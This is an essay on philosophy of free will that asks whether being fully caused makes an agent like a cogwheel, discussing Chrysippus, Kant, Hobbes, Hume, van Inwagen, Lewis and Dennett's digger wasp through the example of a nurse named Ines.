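# Does being fully caused make an agent a cogwheel, and its agency worthless?

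## The objection stated step by step

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people can act freely if every event has earlier causes. Much of the argument concerns blame, such as whether a thief deserves punishment if his past made him steal. A related objection concerns the worth of agency, the capacity to act on one's own motivations in pursuit of goals. Motivations are the desires, intentions and values that move an agent to act. The objection holds that causes outside a person produce her desires and her desires produce her actions, so she is a moving part and her agency is worth nothing.

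The objection compares a fully caused agent to a wheel in a mechanical clock. A falling weight turns one wheel, which turns the next, until the last wheel moves the hands. The last wheel does move them, but its direction and speed depend on the wheel before it and on the number of teeth the clockmaker cut. Ines, a nurse, accepts a job at a clinic in another city because she wants better pay and wants to live near her sister. She did not choose those wants. They came from her upbringing, her temperament and a rent increase, each of which had causes reaching back to before her birth. So Ines seems to sign the contract in the same way that the last wheel moves the hands.

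"The last cogwheel" is a label for this argument, not a quotation from any philosopher, but the parts of the argument are old. Comparisons of living bodies with clocks and automata go back to the early modern period, as Esposito recounts in *Homo ex Machina*. In *Thoughts on Necessity* (1774), John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, describes a scheme in which all thoughts depend on vibrations of the brain's fibres and actions unavoidably follow. He reports that one man who held this view "did not think himself a sinner", although the man admitted that he often felt wrong tempers. Schopenhauer made the point about desires when he said that a man can do what he wills but cannot will what he wills, a line Van Cleave quotes at the head of his textbook chapter, *The problem of free will and determinism*.

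In full, the argument has seven steps.

1. An agent's motivations fully cause its actions.
2. Earlier events fully cause those motivations, and the chain leads back in the end to events outside the agent.
3. So the agent only passes on what it received, as the last cogwheel in a train passes on motion.
4. A cogwheel has no freedom and is not an agent.
5. So the agent has no more freedom or agency than a cogwheel.
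6. Agency has value only if it includes a freedom that cogwheels lack.
7. So what we call agency has no value.

Steps (1), (2), (4) and (6) are assumptions. Steps (3), (5) and (7) each begin with "so", but only (7) follows from the steps before it. If agency has value only where it includes a freedom that cogwheels lack, and agents have no such freedom, then their agency has no value. Step (3) adds the word "only", which (1) and (2) do not support, and step (5) holds only if the comparison with the cogwheel does.

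Step (5) also makes two claims, that the agent lacks freedom and that it lacks agency, and step (7) depends only on the first. The objection therefore involves three conclusions: there is no agency, there is no freedom of the kind blame requires, and agency has no value. Someone could hold that Ines deserves no credit for moving closer to her sister and still think that she chose to move and that it was good she could.

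### Determinism and mechanism

Steps (1) and (2) usually rest on two theses. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. If it is true, the state of the world in 1850, plus the laws, settles that Ines will sign. Mechanism is the thesis that the workings of physical parts can fully explain behaviour, without mention of purposes. If it is true, a complete account of her nerves and muscles explains the movement of the pen without mentioning her wish to live near her sister.

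Determinism and mechanism could each be true without the other. Kadri Vihvelin points out in *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2022) that nonphysical minds might obey deterministic laws, in which case determinism would be true and mechanism false. Conversely, the fundamental laws might give only chances. An earlier version of her entry notes that we could then give up determinism and still explain human behaviour, like everything else, by natural processes. The clock combines the two theses into mechanistic determinism.

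The objection depends less on physics than one might expect. If nature contains real chance, steps (1) and (2) are false as they stand, because they include the word "fully". But an objector can easily weaken them to allow for chance, since a cogwheel whose teeth slip at random once in a million turns is no freer than one that never slips.

Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether free will can exist if determinism is true. Compatibilists think it can, so they can say that Ines accepted the job freely even though the past settled that she would. Incompatibilists think that if the past settled her answer, she did not give it freely, however it felt to her. Sofia Bonicalzi and Mario De Caro, introducing a collection on the history of free will in Argumenta (2025), find both positions long before they had names. The early compatibilists required only that people act on their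 own desires, reasons and intentions, without outside coercion.

Incompatibilists disagree about whether determinism is true. Libertarians hold that we have free will, so determinism is false, while hard determinists accept determinism and deny that we have free will. The cogwheel objector agrees with the hard determinists on the half of step (5) about freedom, but also makes a claim about value that many of them would reject.

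It also helps to distinguish free will from responsibility. Vihvelin observes that one can consistently believe that people have free will but that, for other reasons, nobody is ever morally responsible. One can also believe the reverse.

### Fate and bypassing

Some of the gloom around determinism comes from confusing it with fatalism, the thesis that an outcome will come whatever anyone does. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, attributes the supposed guarantee to the will of the gods, divine foreknowledge or some purpose built into the universe, and not to natural causes. If fate has Ines working at the clinic, she will end up there whether she accepts the offer, refuses it, loses the letter or emigrates. Under determinism, she ends up there because she accepts the offer, and if she had refused it she would be somewhere else.

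The eighteenth-century materialist Baron d'Holbach treated a choice that has earlier causes as if it had no effect. He compared man to a swimmer in a current who thinks himself free because he sometimes consents to go where the water is taking him anyway. Vihvelin quotes the passage as an example of a common first response to determinism, and reports wide agreement, even among incompatibilists, that the response is a mistake. A choice can have earlier causes and still affect what happens.

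The cogwheel is a better image than the swimmer on this point, because the swimmer's strokes make no difference to where he lands, while removing the last wheel from a clock stops its hands. Someone who uses the cogwheel image can therefore grant that what the agent does affects the result, and deny only that the contribution is the agent's own.

The other mistake is to confuse determinism with bypassing, in which an action's causes do not run through the agent's own thoughts, desires and decisions. Suppose Ines is still undecided when a surgeon stimulates a nerve in her arm and her hand signs the contract, without her thinking playing any part. Ordinarily, she would sign mainly because of her thinking, after working out the rent, picturing Sundays with her sister and making up her mind. Determinism adds that each of these events had causes, but it does not remove any of them from the chain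 that led to her signature. If her sums had come out differently, she might not have signed.

Some people may fail to see the difference. The free will entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes survey evidence that many do, along with reasons to doubt that interpretation. There are serious arguments that conscious thought influences behaviour less than we suppose, but Vihvelin notes that they have nothing to do with determinism. The cogwheel objector also cannot use them, because in step (1) the agent's motivations cause her actions, which is incompatible with bypassing.

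### From causes to cogwheels

With fate and bypassing set aside, steps (1) and (2) give a chain of sufficient causes that starts outside Ines, runs through her wants and ends in her signature. Step (3) adds that she *only* hands on what reaches her. This is literally true of a cogwheel. A wheel with 20 teeth, driven by a wheel with 60, turns three times in the opposite direction for each turn of the driver, and that ratio is all it contributes. No such ratio describes Ines. She would have refused the same offer with night shifts added, because she remembers what nights did to her in her last post. An influential compatibilist account, set out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, makes this sensitivity to reasons the mark of free action. The mechanism that has it can be fully deterministic.

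The cogwheel is one of a family of comparisons. Vihvelin gives their general form: if determinism is true, we are like billiard balls, windup toys, puppets or robots; such things have no free will; so we have none. She replies that things can share a feature and still differ in relevant ways. Billiard balls and windup toys have no minds, and free will requires one. The choice of comparison also affects how persuasive the argument is. Her earlier version described the incompatibilist as fearing that we are responsible only as a chess-playing computer is responsible for its moves. Her revised version uses a dog or a young child instead. If determinism is true, earlier events fully cause what computers, dogs, children and cogwheels do, but few people would conclude that a child can do no more than a cogwheel.

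It is also odd to compare a whole person with one part of a machine. In letters of 1707 and 1708 to the theologian Samuel Clarke, the English freethinker Anthony Collins, a determinist and compatibilist, argued that a whole can have powers that none of its parts have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* reports his examples. The parts of a clock have different powers from one another, and the clock has powers that none of them has. The eye contributes to sight, and a small change in its parts can end that power. Clarke answered that the eye's power to see was a fiction and not a real property, which is hard to believe.

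Collins's point also bears on the "disappearing agent" objection, which *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) traces through several decades of writing on action. The objection is that a close look at an action reveals only a cluster of causes and effects, with no agent among them. But no single wheel in a clock keeps time either, so failing to find an agent among the parts is poor evidence that the whole is not one.

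An objector can answer that all this is a matter of degree. *Decisions, Decisions*, a post on the blog Do the Math, starts from Newton's cradle, the desk toy of hanging steel balls in which dropping three balls at one end sends three out at the other. The post argues that such inanimate "decisions" and our own lie on one continuum of complexity, and that all of them obey the laws of physics. That may well be right, and compatibilists can accept it. The two ends of a continuum still differ, and a thing can obey physics throughout while its organisation lets it remember, compare and plan.

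Nobody disputes step (4) if it is only about cogwheels. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) cites a 2009 account that characterises agency by individuality, interactional asymmetry (roughly, the agent acts on its surroundings rather than merely undergoing them) and normativity (things can go well or badly by its own standards). A cogwheel has none of these. The problem arises when "cogwheel" is replaced with "machine", which has more than one sense. *Irreversibility in physics stemming from unpredictable symbol-handling agents* (2016) quotes the historian Jessica Riskin on the seventeenth-century model, in which a mechanism is passive by definition and moves only when outside forces move it. *We're not mere machines*, a University of Southampton teaching slide by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, takes a machine to be any system that operates by the causal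 laws of physics. The objection needs a single sense in which people are machines and machines are not agents. In Harnad's sense people are machines, but that doesn't settle whether they are agents. In the older sense machines are not agents, but it is an open question whether people are machines.

Incompatibilists have a better argument for the freedom half of step (5), one that does not need the analogy. They can say that the shared feature is the one that matters. On this view, a free agent must be the ultimate source of her action, so nothing outside her can be sufficient for it. Roderick Chisholm held in 1964 that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved", and Robert Kane argued in 1996 that the chain of explanation must end in the agent's own willing. The lawyer Clarence Darrow made a similar demand when defending a client in 1924, arguing that the boy did not make himself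 and yet was to be punished. In the earlier version, Vihvelin calls this the desperate defence attorney's argument and points out that it would excuse everyone, since none of us made ourselves.

The clock illustrates the demand for complete self-causation but does not support it. If the demand is sound, Ines lacks freedom whether or not she resembles a cogwheel. The New Atlantis' *How Can I Possibly Be Free?* argues that the demand is unsound because it is impossible to meet and would empty freedom of its content. It is hard to see what a self could base its choices on if it had to choose all its own motivations. Whether blame nonetheless requires complete self-causation is a harder question, and the dispute over step (5) is largely about that.

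### Which value is at stake

Value first appears in step (6), which some writers pass over as though it were obvious. VoegelinView's *determinism and the good life are incompatible* holds that without agency there are only "sequences of events", in which nobody argues with anybody and persuasion is an illusion. This inference goes from the loss of agency to the loss of everything worthwhile, so it relies on the claim about agency, the weaker half of step (5). An objector who claims only a loss of freedom has to say which value depends on that freedom, and there are at least four candidates.

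The free-will literature mostly discusses desert. Basic desert means deserving praise or blame just for what one did, regardless of any good that giving it would do. If Ines broke a promise to her old ward by leaving, her colleagues may think she deserves reproach even if it would do no good. Step (6) is at its most plausible here, since it seems unfair to blame someone in this sense for what she could not help.

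Another candidate is the value of originating something that was not already going to happen. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this originative value. The cogwheel picture threatens it most directly, because a cogwheel passes motion on and does not start it.

The good of running one's own life is different. It matters to Ines that she decides where she works, and not her father or her employer. Even a determined world can contain one Ines who decides for herself and another whose father decides for her, and the first has a good that the second lacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causally determined agents can still do what they want to do. *Free Will*, a chapter by David Weissman, sets out the opposing view, in which autonomy is a conceit and humans, like windstorms, are passing moments in causal histories that began long ago.

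The last is moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, so that others can owe one something. Step (6) looks plainly wrong about moral status, since we owe an infant a great deal even though it lacks the kind of freedom that blame requires.

Eight cases, most of them thought experiments from the free-will literature, put pressure on particular steps.

| Case | What it involves | Steps under test |
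|---|---|---|
| The Stoic cylinder and Kant's turnspit | A cylinder rolls because of its shape once someone pushes it; a roasting spit turns by itself once someone winds it | (3) |
| The digger wasp | An insect repeats the same routine each time an experimenter disturbs it | (4), (5) |
| Frankfurt's addicts | People share a craving but differ in whether they want to have it | (1), (3) |
| Professor Plum | Neuroscientists manipulate a man so that he decides to kill | (2), (5) |
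| Decisions explained by neurons | Survey participants judge people whose choices have a complete explanation in brain events | (1) |
| Sapolsky's biological machines | The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that biology and environment leave no room for free will | (2), (5) |
| A programmed system | A machine pursues goals that its makers gave it | (2), (4) |
| Nozick and the value of a caused life | Nozick asks what a life can add to the world if outside causes produced it | (6), (7) |

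## The Stoic cylinder and Kant's turnspit: do inner causes make an action one's own?

According to step (3), an agent only passes on what it received. This was a problem for Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC. He believed that fate, an unbroken chain of causes running from eternity, governs everything, yet he also held that people are responsible for what they do. His own books on the subject are lost. We know his answer mainly from two Roman writers, Cicero in *De Fato* (translated 1942) and Gellius in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), and scholars disagree about how faithfully Cicero reports it.

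### The push and the shape

Cicero sets out the argument that Chrysippus had to meet. If everything happens by fate, everything has an earlier cause, including desire and whatever follows from it, such as assent, the Stoics' word for the mind's acceptance that things are as they appear. The cause of a desire does not lie within us, so the desire is not in our power, and neither are the assent and the action that follow from it. Praise, blame, honours and punishments would then all be unjust. The argument's proponents thought that conclusion plainly false and inferred that not everything happens by fate. Without that last inference, their argument is close to steps (1) and (2) of the cogwheel objection, but with a conclusion about blame and not about the worth of agency.

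Chrysippus replied that some causes are "perfect and principal", while others only help or trigger. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving but does not give it the capacity to roll, which comes from its shape. In the same way, an impression leaves its stamp on the mind, but the assent comes from the mind's own force and nature. Suppose that Ines and another nurse on her ward receive identical letters offering the job in the other city. Ines accepts, while her colleague, who has a husband and a garden where she lives, throws the letter away. The letters gave both women something to decide, but they decided differently because of differences between the women themselves.

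Gellius, writing in the second century AD, reports how Chrysippus used the comparison against wrongdoers. In Chrysippus's view, minds that nature has made well easily withstand the pressures of fate, while rough and ignorant minds fall into one fault after another even under slight pressure or none. He therefore says that nobody should listen to wicked people who, when caught, take refuge in fate "as if in the asylum of some shrine".

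He has a point about excuses. Being pushed excuses someone who breaks a vase because the breakage did not come from her. If she says "My character made me do it," she admits that it did. The comparison also counts against the word "only" in step (3). A rolling cylinder does more than pass on a push, since a cube given the same push would have stopped.

But something also gave the cylinder its shape. Pierre Bayle, the French critic whom Leibniz answered in much of his late work, objected that a cylinder is regular or uneven depending on how the craftsman made it. Chrysippus seems to have granted that people's characters are caused too. Gellius reports that he attributed bad character to nature and a lack of education, and added that it is fated that bad characters do wrong. Cicero judged that Chrysippus tried to act as umpire between the believers in necessity and their opponents, but ended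 up supporting necessity against his will. Gellius calls the cylinder a neat illustration, but closes his chapter by quoting Cicero to much the same effect.

Cicero makes two further points that bear on step (3), the first about long chains of causes. In a play by Ennius, a speaker wishes that nobody had felled the pines on Mount Pelion to build a ship, because then Medea would never have left home and fallen disastrously in love. Cicero remarks that one could go on to wish that no tree had ever grown on Pelion, or that the mountain did not exist, and never reach the thing that caused her love. Likewise, a well-dressed traveller does not cause a highwayman to rob him. Step (2) survives this, because a determinist claims that the whole state of the world at an earlier time was enough, not that the pines alone were. But if we trace the causes of Ines's signature back to events outside her,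 we may find thousands of things without which she would not have signed, and none that explains her signing as well as her own reasons do.

People, unlike cylinders, can also notice faults in their own character and work to change them. Cicero admits that nature makes some of us quick and others slow, but denies that this settles what we do. His example is the philosopher Stilpo, whose friends wrote that he was by nature fond of drink and women, but had mastered himself so completely through study that nobody ever saw him drunk. Cicero credits will, effort and training. An objector can fairly say that something also caused Stilpo to take up study. But it would be strange to say that Stilpo only passed on what he received, when he received a craving for wine and lived soberly.

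### Liberty as the absence of hindrance

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Thomas Hobbes and David Hume gave compatibilism its classical form, on which people are free when they do as they will and nothing hinders them. Hobbes thought that earlier events necessitate every event. He wrote that the rival idea, that a free agent can fail to act even when everything needed for the action is in place, "implies a contradiction, and is nonsense" (quoted in Herzberg and von Wachter, *Causality, Free Will, and Divine Action*, 2019). He described deliberation as a run of alternating desires and aversions, and the will as the last of them before the action. Ines wants the pay, dreads the move, wants to be near her sister, and signs. On this view she signs freely, because nobody stopped her from leaving or forced her to sign.

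*The social & political ideas of some great thinkers* cites Hobbes's remark that liberty belongs "no lesse to Irrationall and Inanimate creatures, than to Rationall". Water has liberty in this sense when it runs downhill unchecked, and a cogwheel must have it too when nothing obstructs its turning. A follower of Hobbes can therefore reject the half of step (4) that denies a cogwheel any freedom. But this won't reassure anyone worried by the objection, because it gives Ines liberty only in a sense that also applies to a clock.

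According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will*, Hume first described a "liberty of spontaneity", which is acting on one's own willings and desires without external obstacles such as prison walls. He insisted that causing someone to act is different from compelling her. Later he wrote of a "hypothetical liberty": if we choose to stay still, we may, and if we choose to move, we may. He thought everyone who is not in chains has this liberty.

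Hume's account distinguishes Ines from the wheel, which has no will, and from a prisoner, who has a will but cannot act on it. People care about those differences, but the account covers only the link between will and action. Reid, in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788), objected that a moral agent's liberty is a power over the determinations of the will. If Ines's willing follows necessarily from something involuntary, Reid thinks she is not free, even if she does what she wills.

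### The wound-up spit

In the same year, Kant attacked a broader version of this idea in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. He wrote that some people call an effect free when its cause lies inside the thing that acts. On this view, a projectile is free while it flies, because nothing outside is driving it any more, and a clock is free because it moves its own hands. Our actions would be free in the same sense, because their causes are our own ideas and desires. Kant called this "a wretched subterfuge".

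Kant had Leibniz in mind, whose theory puts causes inside the agent more thoroughly than any other. Leibniz described the soul as a kind of spiritual automaton. He held that bodies do not act on souls. Each soul passes from one state to the next by its own law, and God has arranged from the start that its states match what happens in its body. Unlike Chrysippus's cylinder, which needs a hand to start it, the soul needs no push from any other created thing, and Leibniz asked how anyone could want more independence than that. He also denied that a soul's motives necessitate its choice. On his view, Ines will certainly take the course to which she is most inclined, but it would not be a contradiction for her to take another.

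Kant was not persuaded. He argued that it makes no difference whether matter or ideas drive the automaton. If our freedom consisted only in being driven by ideas, he thought, it would be "nothing better than the freedom of a turnspit". A turnspit was a kitchen machine that, once wound up, turned roasting meat before the fire by itself.

Kant's reason has to do with time. On the ordinary view of time, whatever I do now is the necessary result of what existed before. Since the past is no longer in my power, the grounds of my action are not in my power when I act, and so I am not free. This reasoning applies whether those grounds were in someone else's hand, in my nerves or in my most careful thinking. Kant adds that even if nothing foreign had ever acted on me, not even God, and everything that determines my existence had always been within me, I would still be continuing a series of events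 that I could never begin.

So Kant's argument does not need the last part of step (2), where the chain of causes leads outside the agent. An immortal being whose causes had always lain within it would be as badly off as Ines. But the argument has a gap, because what is out of my power now may once have been in my power. Suppose Ines spent last spring thinking hard about what she wanted from her life. She cannot change that now, but she was in charge of her thinking then. Kant must reply that by last spring the previous winter was already out of her power, and so on back. A compatibilist will answer that being in control at a given time means that one's action depends on what one thinks at that time, and does not require control over everything that led to those thoughts.

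Kant's claim was narrower than step (7). He thought inner mechanism ruled out the freedom on which moral law and responsibility depend, but allowed that it might leave what he called psychological freedom. A human being who worked like Leibniz's automaton would still think and be conscious of herself. Kant had some respect for the English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley, who accepted the mechanism and declared repentance absurd, and considered him more candid than writers who accepted the mechanism but kept using the word "freedom".

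### A self outside time

Kant rejected the obvious escape, which is to say that some actions have no sufficient cause, because exempting an action from causal law would leave it to "blind chance". Cicero had made a similar complaint about Epicurus, who tried to break the necessity of fate by having atoms swerve slightly without a cause, which explains nothing.

Kant instead kept causal necessity for everything in time and placed freedom outside time. He held that time belongs to the way things appear to us, not to things as they are in themselves. The Ines who signs a contract on a Tuesday is an appearance, and her conduct follows from the past. Kant thought that if we knew all her motives and circumstances, we could predict what she would do as reliably as an eclipse. But Ines as she is in herself is not in time, so no earlier event determines her will. Her whole life expresses a character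 that she gives herself. Kant concluded that when she does wrong, she can truly say that she could have left it undone, even though the past settled that she would do it.

This solution raises two serious difficulties. Choosing seems to take time, since a person who chooses is first undecided and then decided, and it is hard to say what choosing could be for a self to which nothing happens before or after anything else. The second difficulty is that Ines's signature follows from the rent increase, her upbringing and her grandparents' lives. If her timeless choice is to make a difference to the signature without breaking that chain, it must somehow include the chain as well. Kant does say that the action, "with all the past which determines it", belongs to the character that a person makes for himself. But the same past also determines what millions of other people do, and each of their timeless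 choices has to fit it too.

The view has harsh consequences too. Kant discusses children who show depravity early, despite an education that benefited others, and whom people therefore consider born villains. He defends blaming them just as we blame anyone else. He argues that their conduct comes from evil principles they freely adopted, and that they are all the more culpable because those principles do not change. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the theory.

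Kant thought that theoretical reason could show only that the timeless self's freedom is not impossible, and that the moral law entitles us to assume it. He pointed to conscience as evidence from experience. A man may correctly explain a past wrong by bad habits that grew on him through neglect, but he still reproaches himself if he knows that he was in his senses at the time. Kant conceded that his solution was "scarcely susceptible of a lucid exposition" and asked whether anyone had a clearer one. But he thought the alternative was worse, because if time is real and God made us, then a human being is an automaton like those that the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built, wound up by a "Supreme Artist". Such an automaton closely resembles the manipulated agents of later thought experiments, such as Professor Plum.

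Later incompatibilists have mostly kept Kant's criticism and dropped his solution. They could do so because the criticism rests on a thought that doesn't depend on his metaphysics, namely that if the past settles what someone does, she could not have done otherwise.

### "She would have, had she chosen to"

Kant asks how we can suppose that a thief could have left his theft undone if it was the necessary result of earlier causes. Hume's hypothetical liberty suggests an answer, which the English philosopher G. E. Moore developed in 1912 and philosophers now call the conditional analysis. On this analysis, "Ines could have refused the job" means that she would have refused it if she had chosen to. That can be true in a deterministic world. Although the past settled that she would choose to accept, nothing would have stopped her from refusing if she had chosen to. The matching statement about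 a prisoner who stays in his cell is false, because he would still be there if he had chosen to leave.

The analysis sorts many ordinary cases correctly, but it fails in others. Keith Lehrer gave the best-known counterexample in 1968. Someone offers a man a bowl of red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and does not take one. His arm works, so he would have taken one if he had chosen to. But the aversion prevents him from choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that he could have taken one.

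The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described an opposite case. A golfer misses a very short putt and is furious with himself because he could have holed it. He seems to be right that he could have, but it isn't true that he would have holed it had he chosen to, because he did choose to and tried, and he missed.

Lehrer's case is more damaging. The natural repair is to add that the agent must also have been able to choose otherwise. But if "she could have chosen to refuse" means that she would have chosen to refuse had she chosen to choose it, each choice requires a further choice behind it, without end. Hobbes had already rejected the idea of willing to will for this reason. If we say instead that she simply had the power to choose either way, we accept the power Reid argued for and no longer have an analysis of "could have".

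Several compatibilists, Vihvelin among them, have since tried a different repair, comparing abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is fragile although it would not break if dropped, so "it would break if dropped" is not quite what "fragile" means either. Nobody infers that fragility conflicts with determinism. On this approach, Ines could have refused because she had a working capacity to weigh reasons and choose by them, and the man with the sweets lacked that capacity where sweets were concerned. This explains the difference between them well. An incompatibilist will reply that a general capacity is not enough. A pianist locked out of the concert hall still has the ability to play, but she has no piano. The worry about determinism is that, given the past, no one ever has the chance to use her abilities differently from how she does.

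### The consequence argument

Vihvelin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the arguments for incompatibilism into two groups. The first concerns whether we cause and control our actions in the right way, and it includes the cogwheel objection. The second concerns whether we ever have the power to do otherwise. The best known argument in the second group is the consequence argument. Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher who believes in free will and rejects determinism, gave it its standard form in 1983. It does not compare agents to machines or to anything else.

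The argument defines determinism exactly, as the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, together with all the laws, entails every truth about later times. Let P stand for a complete description of the world in 1850, L for the laws, and S for the statement that Ines signs. Van Inwagen writes "N" before a statement to mean that it is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. He relies on two rules. The first is that nobody has a choice about what is necessarily true. The second, Beta, is that if nobody has a choice about one thing, and nobody has a choice about whether that thing leads to another, then nobody has a choice about the other. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether a dam has burst, or about whether the valley floods if it has, then nobody has a choice about the flood. The argument runs as follows.

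- (a) If determinism is true, then necessarily, if P and L are both true, S is true.
- (b) So, necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, S is true. This is (a) in a different arrangement.
- (c) Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, so N(if P, then if L, then S).
- (d) Nobody has a choice about what the world was like in 1850, so N(P).
- (e) By Beta, from (c) and (d), N(if L, then S).
- (f) Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature, so N(L).
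- (g) By Beta, from (e) and (f), N(S). Nobody, including Ines, has any choice about whether she signs.

The same reasoning applies to every action anyone has ever performed. Kant had already made a claim similar to (d) when he remarked that "time past is no longer in my power." Van Inwagen adds (f) because the past determines what happens only together with the laws of nature.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a fault in Beta. Suppose I have a fair coin that I could toss but don't. I have no choice about its not landing heads, since I can't make a fair coin come up heads. For the same reason, I have no choice about its not landing tails. The two rules together then imply that I have no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But I do, because I could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample but repaired the argument by tightening what "no choice" means,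 so the dispute remained unsettled.

The main compatibilist reply, which David Lewis gave in 1981, concerns (f). If Ines had refused the job, either the world in 1850 or the laws would have had to be different. Lewis thought that it would be the laws. A tiny event, perhaps in her brain just before she decided, would have gone against what is in fact a law of nature. This seems to give her the power to work miracles, so he distinguished two senses of being able to break a law. In the strong sense, a person can do something that would itself break a law or cause a law to be broken, such as throwing a stone faster than light. Nobody can do that. In the weak sense, a person can do something such that, if they did it, a law would have been broken beforehand. To have been able to refuse, Ines needs only the weak ability, since neither her refusal nor anything it caused would have broken a law.

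Lewis argues that the consequence argument equivocates between the strong and weak abilities. If having a choice about the laws means having the strong ability, it is obvious that nobody has one, but (g) does not follow. If it means having the weak ability, (g) follows, but (f) is no longer obvious, and a compatibilist can deny it. Other compatibilists respond similarly to (d). They hold that if Ines had refused, the past would have been slightly different all the way back, but that this does not mean she can change the past.

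Helen Beebee objected in 2003 that Lewis cannot keep the two abilities separate. Deciding is something Ines does, so if she could have decided otherwise, the tiny miracle might have been her decision, and she would then have had the strong ability. A different compatibilist reply draws on theories of what laws are. Vihvelin notes that determinism is neutral between these theories, and on some of them the laws only summarise the regularities in what happens, rather than governing it. What happens includes what Ines does, so on these theories it is less clear that the laws hold independently of her.

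Much of the disagreement is about what "could have done otherwise" means. If it means that Ines could have refused given the same past and the same laws, determinism rules that out almost by definition. If it means that she had the capacity to refuse and nothing stood in her way, determinism does not rule it out. Lewis has shown that van Inwagen's premises do not commit us to the first reading, but not that the second captures what we wanted to know when we asked whether she had to sign, and incompatibilists reasonably say that it does not.

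The outcome matters less for step (3) than it might seem. Someone who accepts (g) can agree that the signature came about through Ines's thinking, and that a woman with different reasons would have thrown the letter away. They would conclude that Ines had no choice, which is a conclusion about freedom, but they would have no grounds for adding that she contributed nothing. If "only passes on" just means that nothing else could have come out, given what went in, then step (3) adds nothing to steps (1) and (2).

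Chrysippus was therefore right that what is inside an agent distinguishes it from an object that someone shoves. But being inside an agent is not enough to make a cause the agent's own, or to make its effects free. The aversion that stops the man with the sweets is inside him, which is why later writers have asked which of a person's desires really belong to her. The turnspit's weight or spring is inside it too. Ines differs from the turnspit in that she would have turned the job down if the contract had included night shifts, whereas a wound-up turnspit goes on turning after the meat has burned.

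## The digger wasp: are all mechanisms equally unfree?

A turnspit clearly doesn't understand cooking, but animals are harder to judge because much of what they do looks sensible. In *Elbow Room* (1984), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett used a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* to explain why people fear that they might be machines themselves, and why he thought most of that fear was misplaced.

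### The wasp and the cricket

Dennett quoted the story from a 1963 book on the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. A female wasp digs a burrow, stings a cricket so that it is paralysed but alive, and shuts it in with her eggs as food for the grubs. Before taking the cricket in, she leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and drags it in. This looks prudent, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. She repeats this if he moves it again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times, and that the wasp never thought of pulling the cricket straight in.

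The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems thoughtful but is a rigid routine. Smith points out in *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology* that this is different from acting for bad reasons. The wasp seems prudent at first, then overcautious, and after a few dozen rounds we stop thinking she has reasons at all.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces Wooldridge's version of the wasp story to a 1931 popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. They compared the wasp's actions to "a set of cog-wheels, each arranged to set the next one going".

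For someone defending step (5), the wasp is more useful than the clock. Few people have mistaken a clock for an agent, so it is a weak comparison for Ines. The wasp looks like an agent until we learn how she works, and a better-informed observer might likewise stop seeing Ines as one. Ines reads the contract twice and pictures Sundays with her sister, which looks like thinking, but the wasp's inspection looked like thinking too.

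The experimenter's role in the story adds a second fear, that of being manipulated. The philosopher von Bülow asks whether, if laws of nature determined all our thinking, there might be beings who could manipulate us as easily as the biologist manipulates the wasp. Keijzer suspects that this kind of manipulation explains much of the story's power. He cites a 2003 study by Barrett and Johnson, in which displays that normally looked alive to people stopped looking alive when the viewers could start them at will. If he is right, the wasp seems to turn into a mere mechanism partly because someone else has complete control over her.

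### What the wasp gets wrong

Dennett locates the fault in the wasp's insensitivity, not in her being caused. Anyone who thinks insects are physical things believed her behaviour had causes before the experimenter touched the cricket. The experiment seems to show that she inspects the burrow whether or not she needs to. A cleverer wasp who had found the burrow undisturbed and came out to a displaced cricket would pull it straight in. Her behaviour would be caused just as much as the first wasp's, but nobody would find her disturbing.

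Dennett answers the fear of manipulation by distinguishing controllers from other causes. The experimenter watches the wasp and adjusts his next move to get the result he wants. The rent increase that helped send Ines to another city was not watching her and did not want anything. Dennett's later lecture *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) contrasts remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone flying a drone can correct its course, while someone who throws a stone causes its flight but cannot steer it afterwards. The past is at most like the thrower, and Ines, unlike the stone, can steer. Dennett still thinks we must guard against real controllers. The writer Sam Harris had remarked that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agreed, but added that loving them includes protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet, which requires keeping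 some of your thinking private.

*Elbow Room* also contains an argument that every physical mind must be sphexish. According to this argument, a mind can avoid sphexishness only by responding to what things mean, for example that the burrow is safe. But a physical system can respond only to physical form, such as the shape of a shadow or the strength of an electrical signal, and form does not determine meaning. Human minds are physical systems, so they cannot avoid sphexishness.

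Smith doubts that the argument uses its terms consistently. The form of a sentence obviously does not settle its meaning, but in the wider sense that the argument needs, physical facts do seem to settle some meanings, as when smoke means fire. He adds that a finite creature meets only finitely many situations, so it does not need an infinitely flexible mind. Dennett's own conclusion was milder than the argument suggests. He thought evolution and learning can shape a brain so that its responses to form track meaning well enough for most purposes, though never perfectly.

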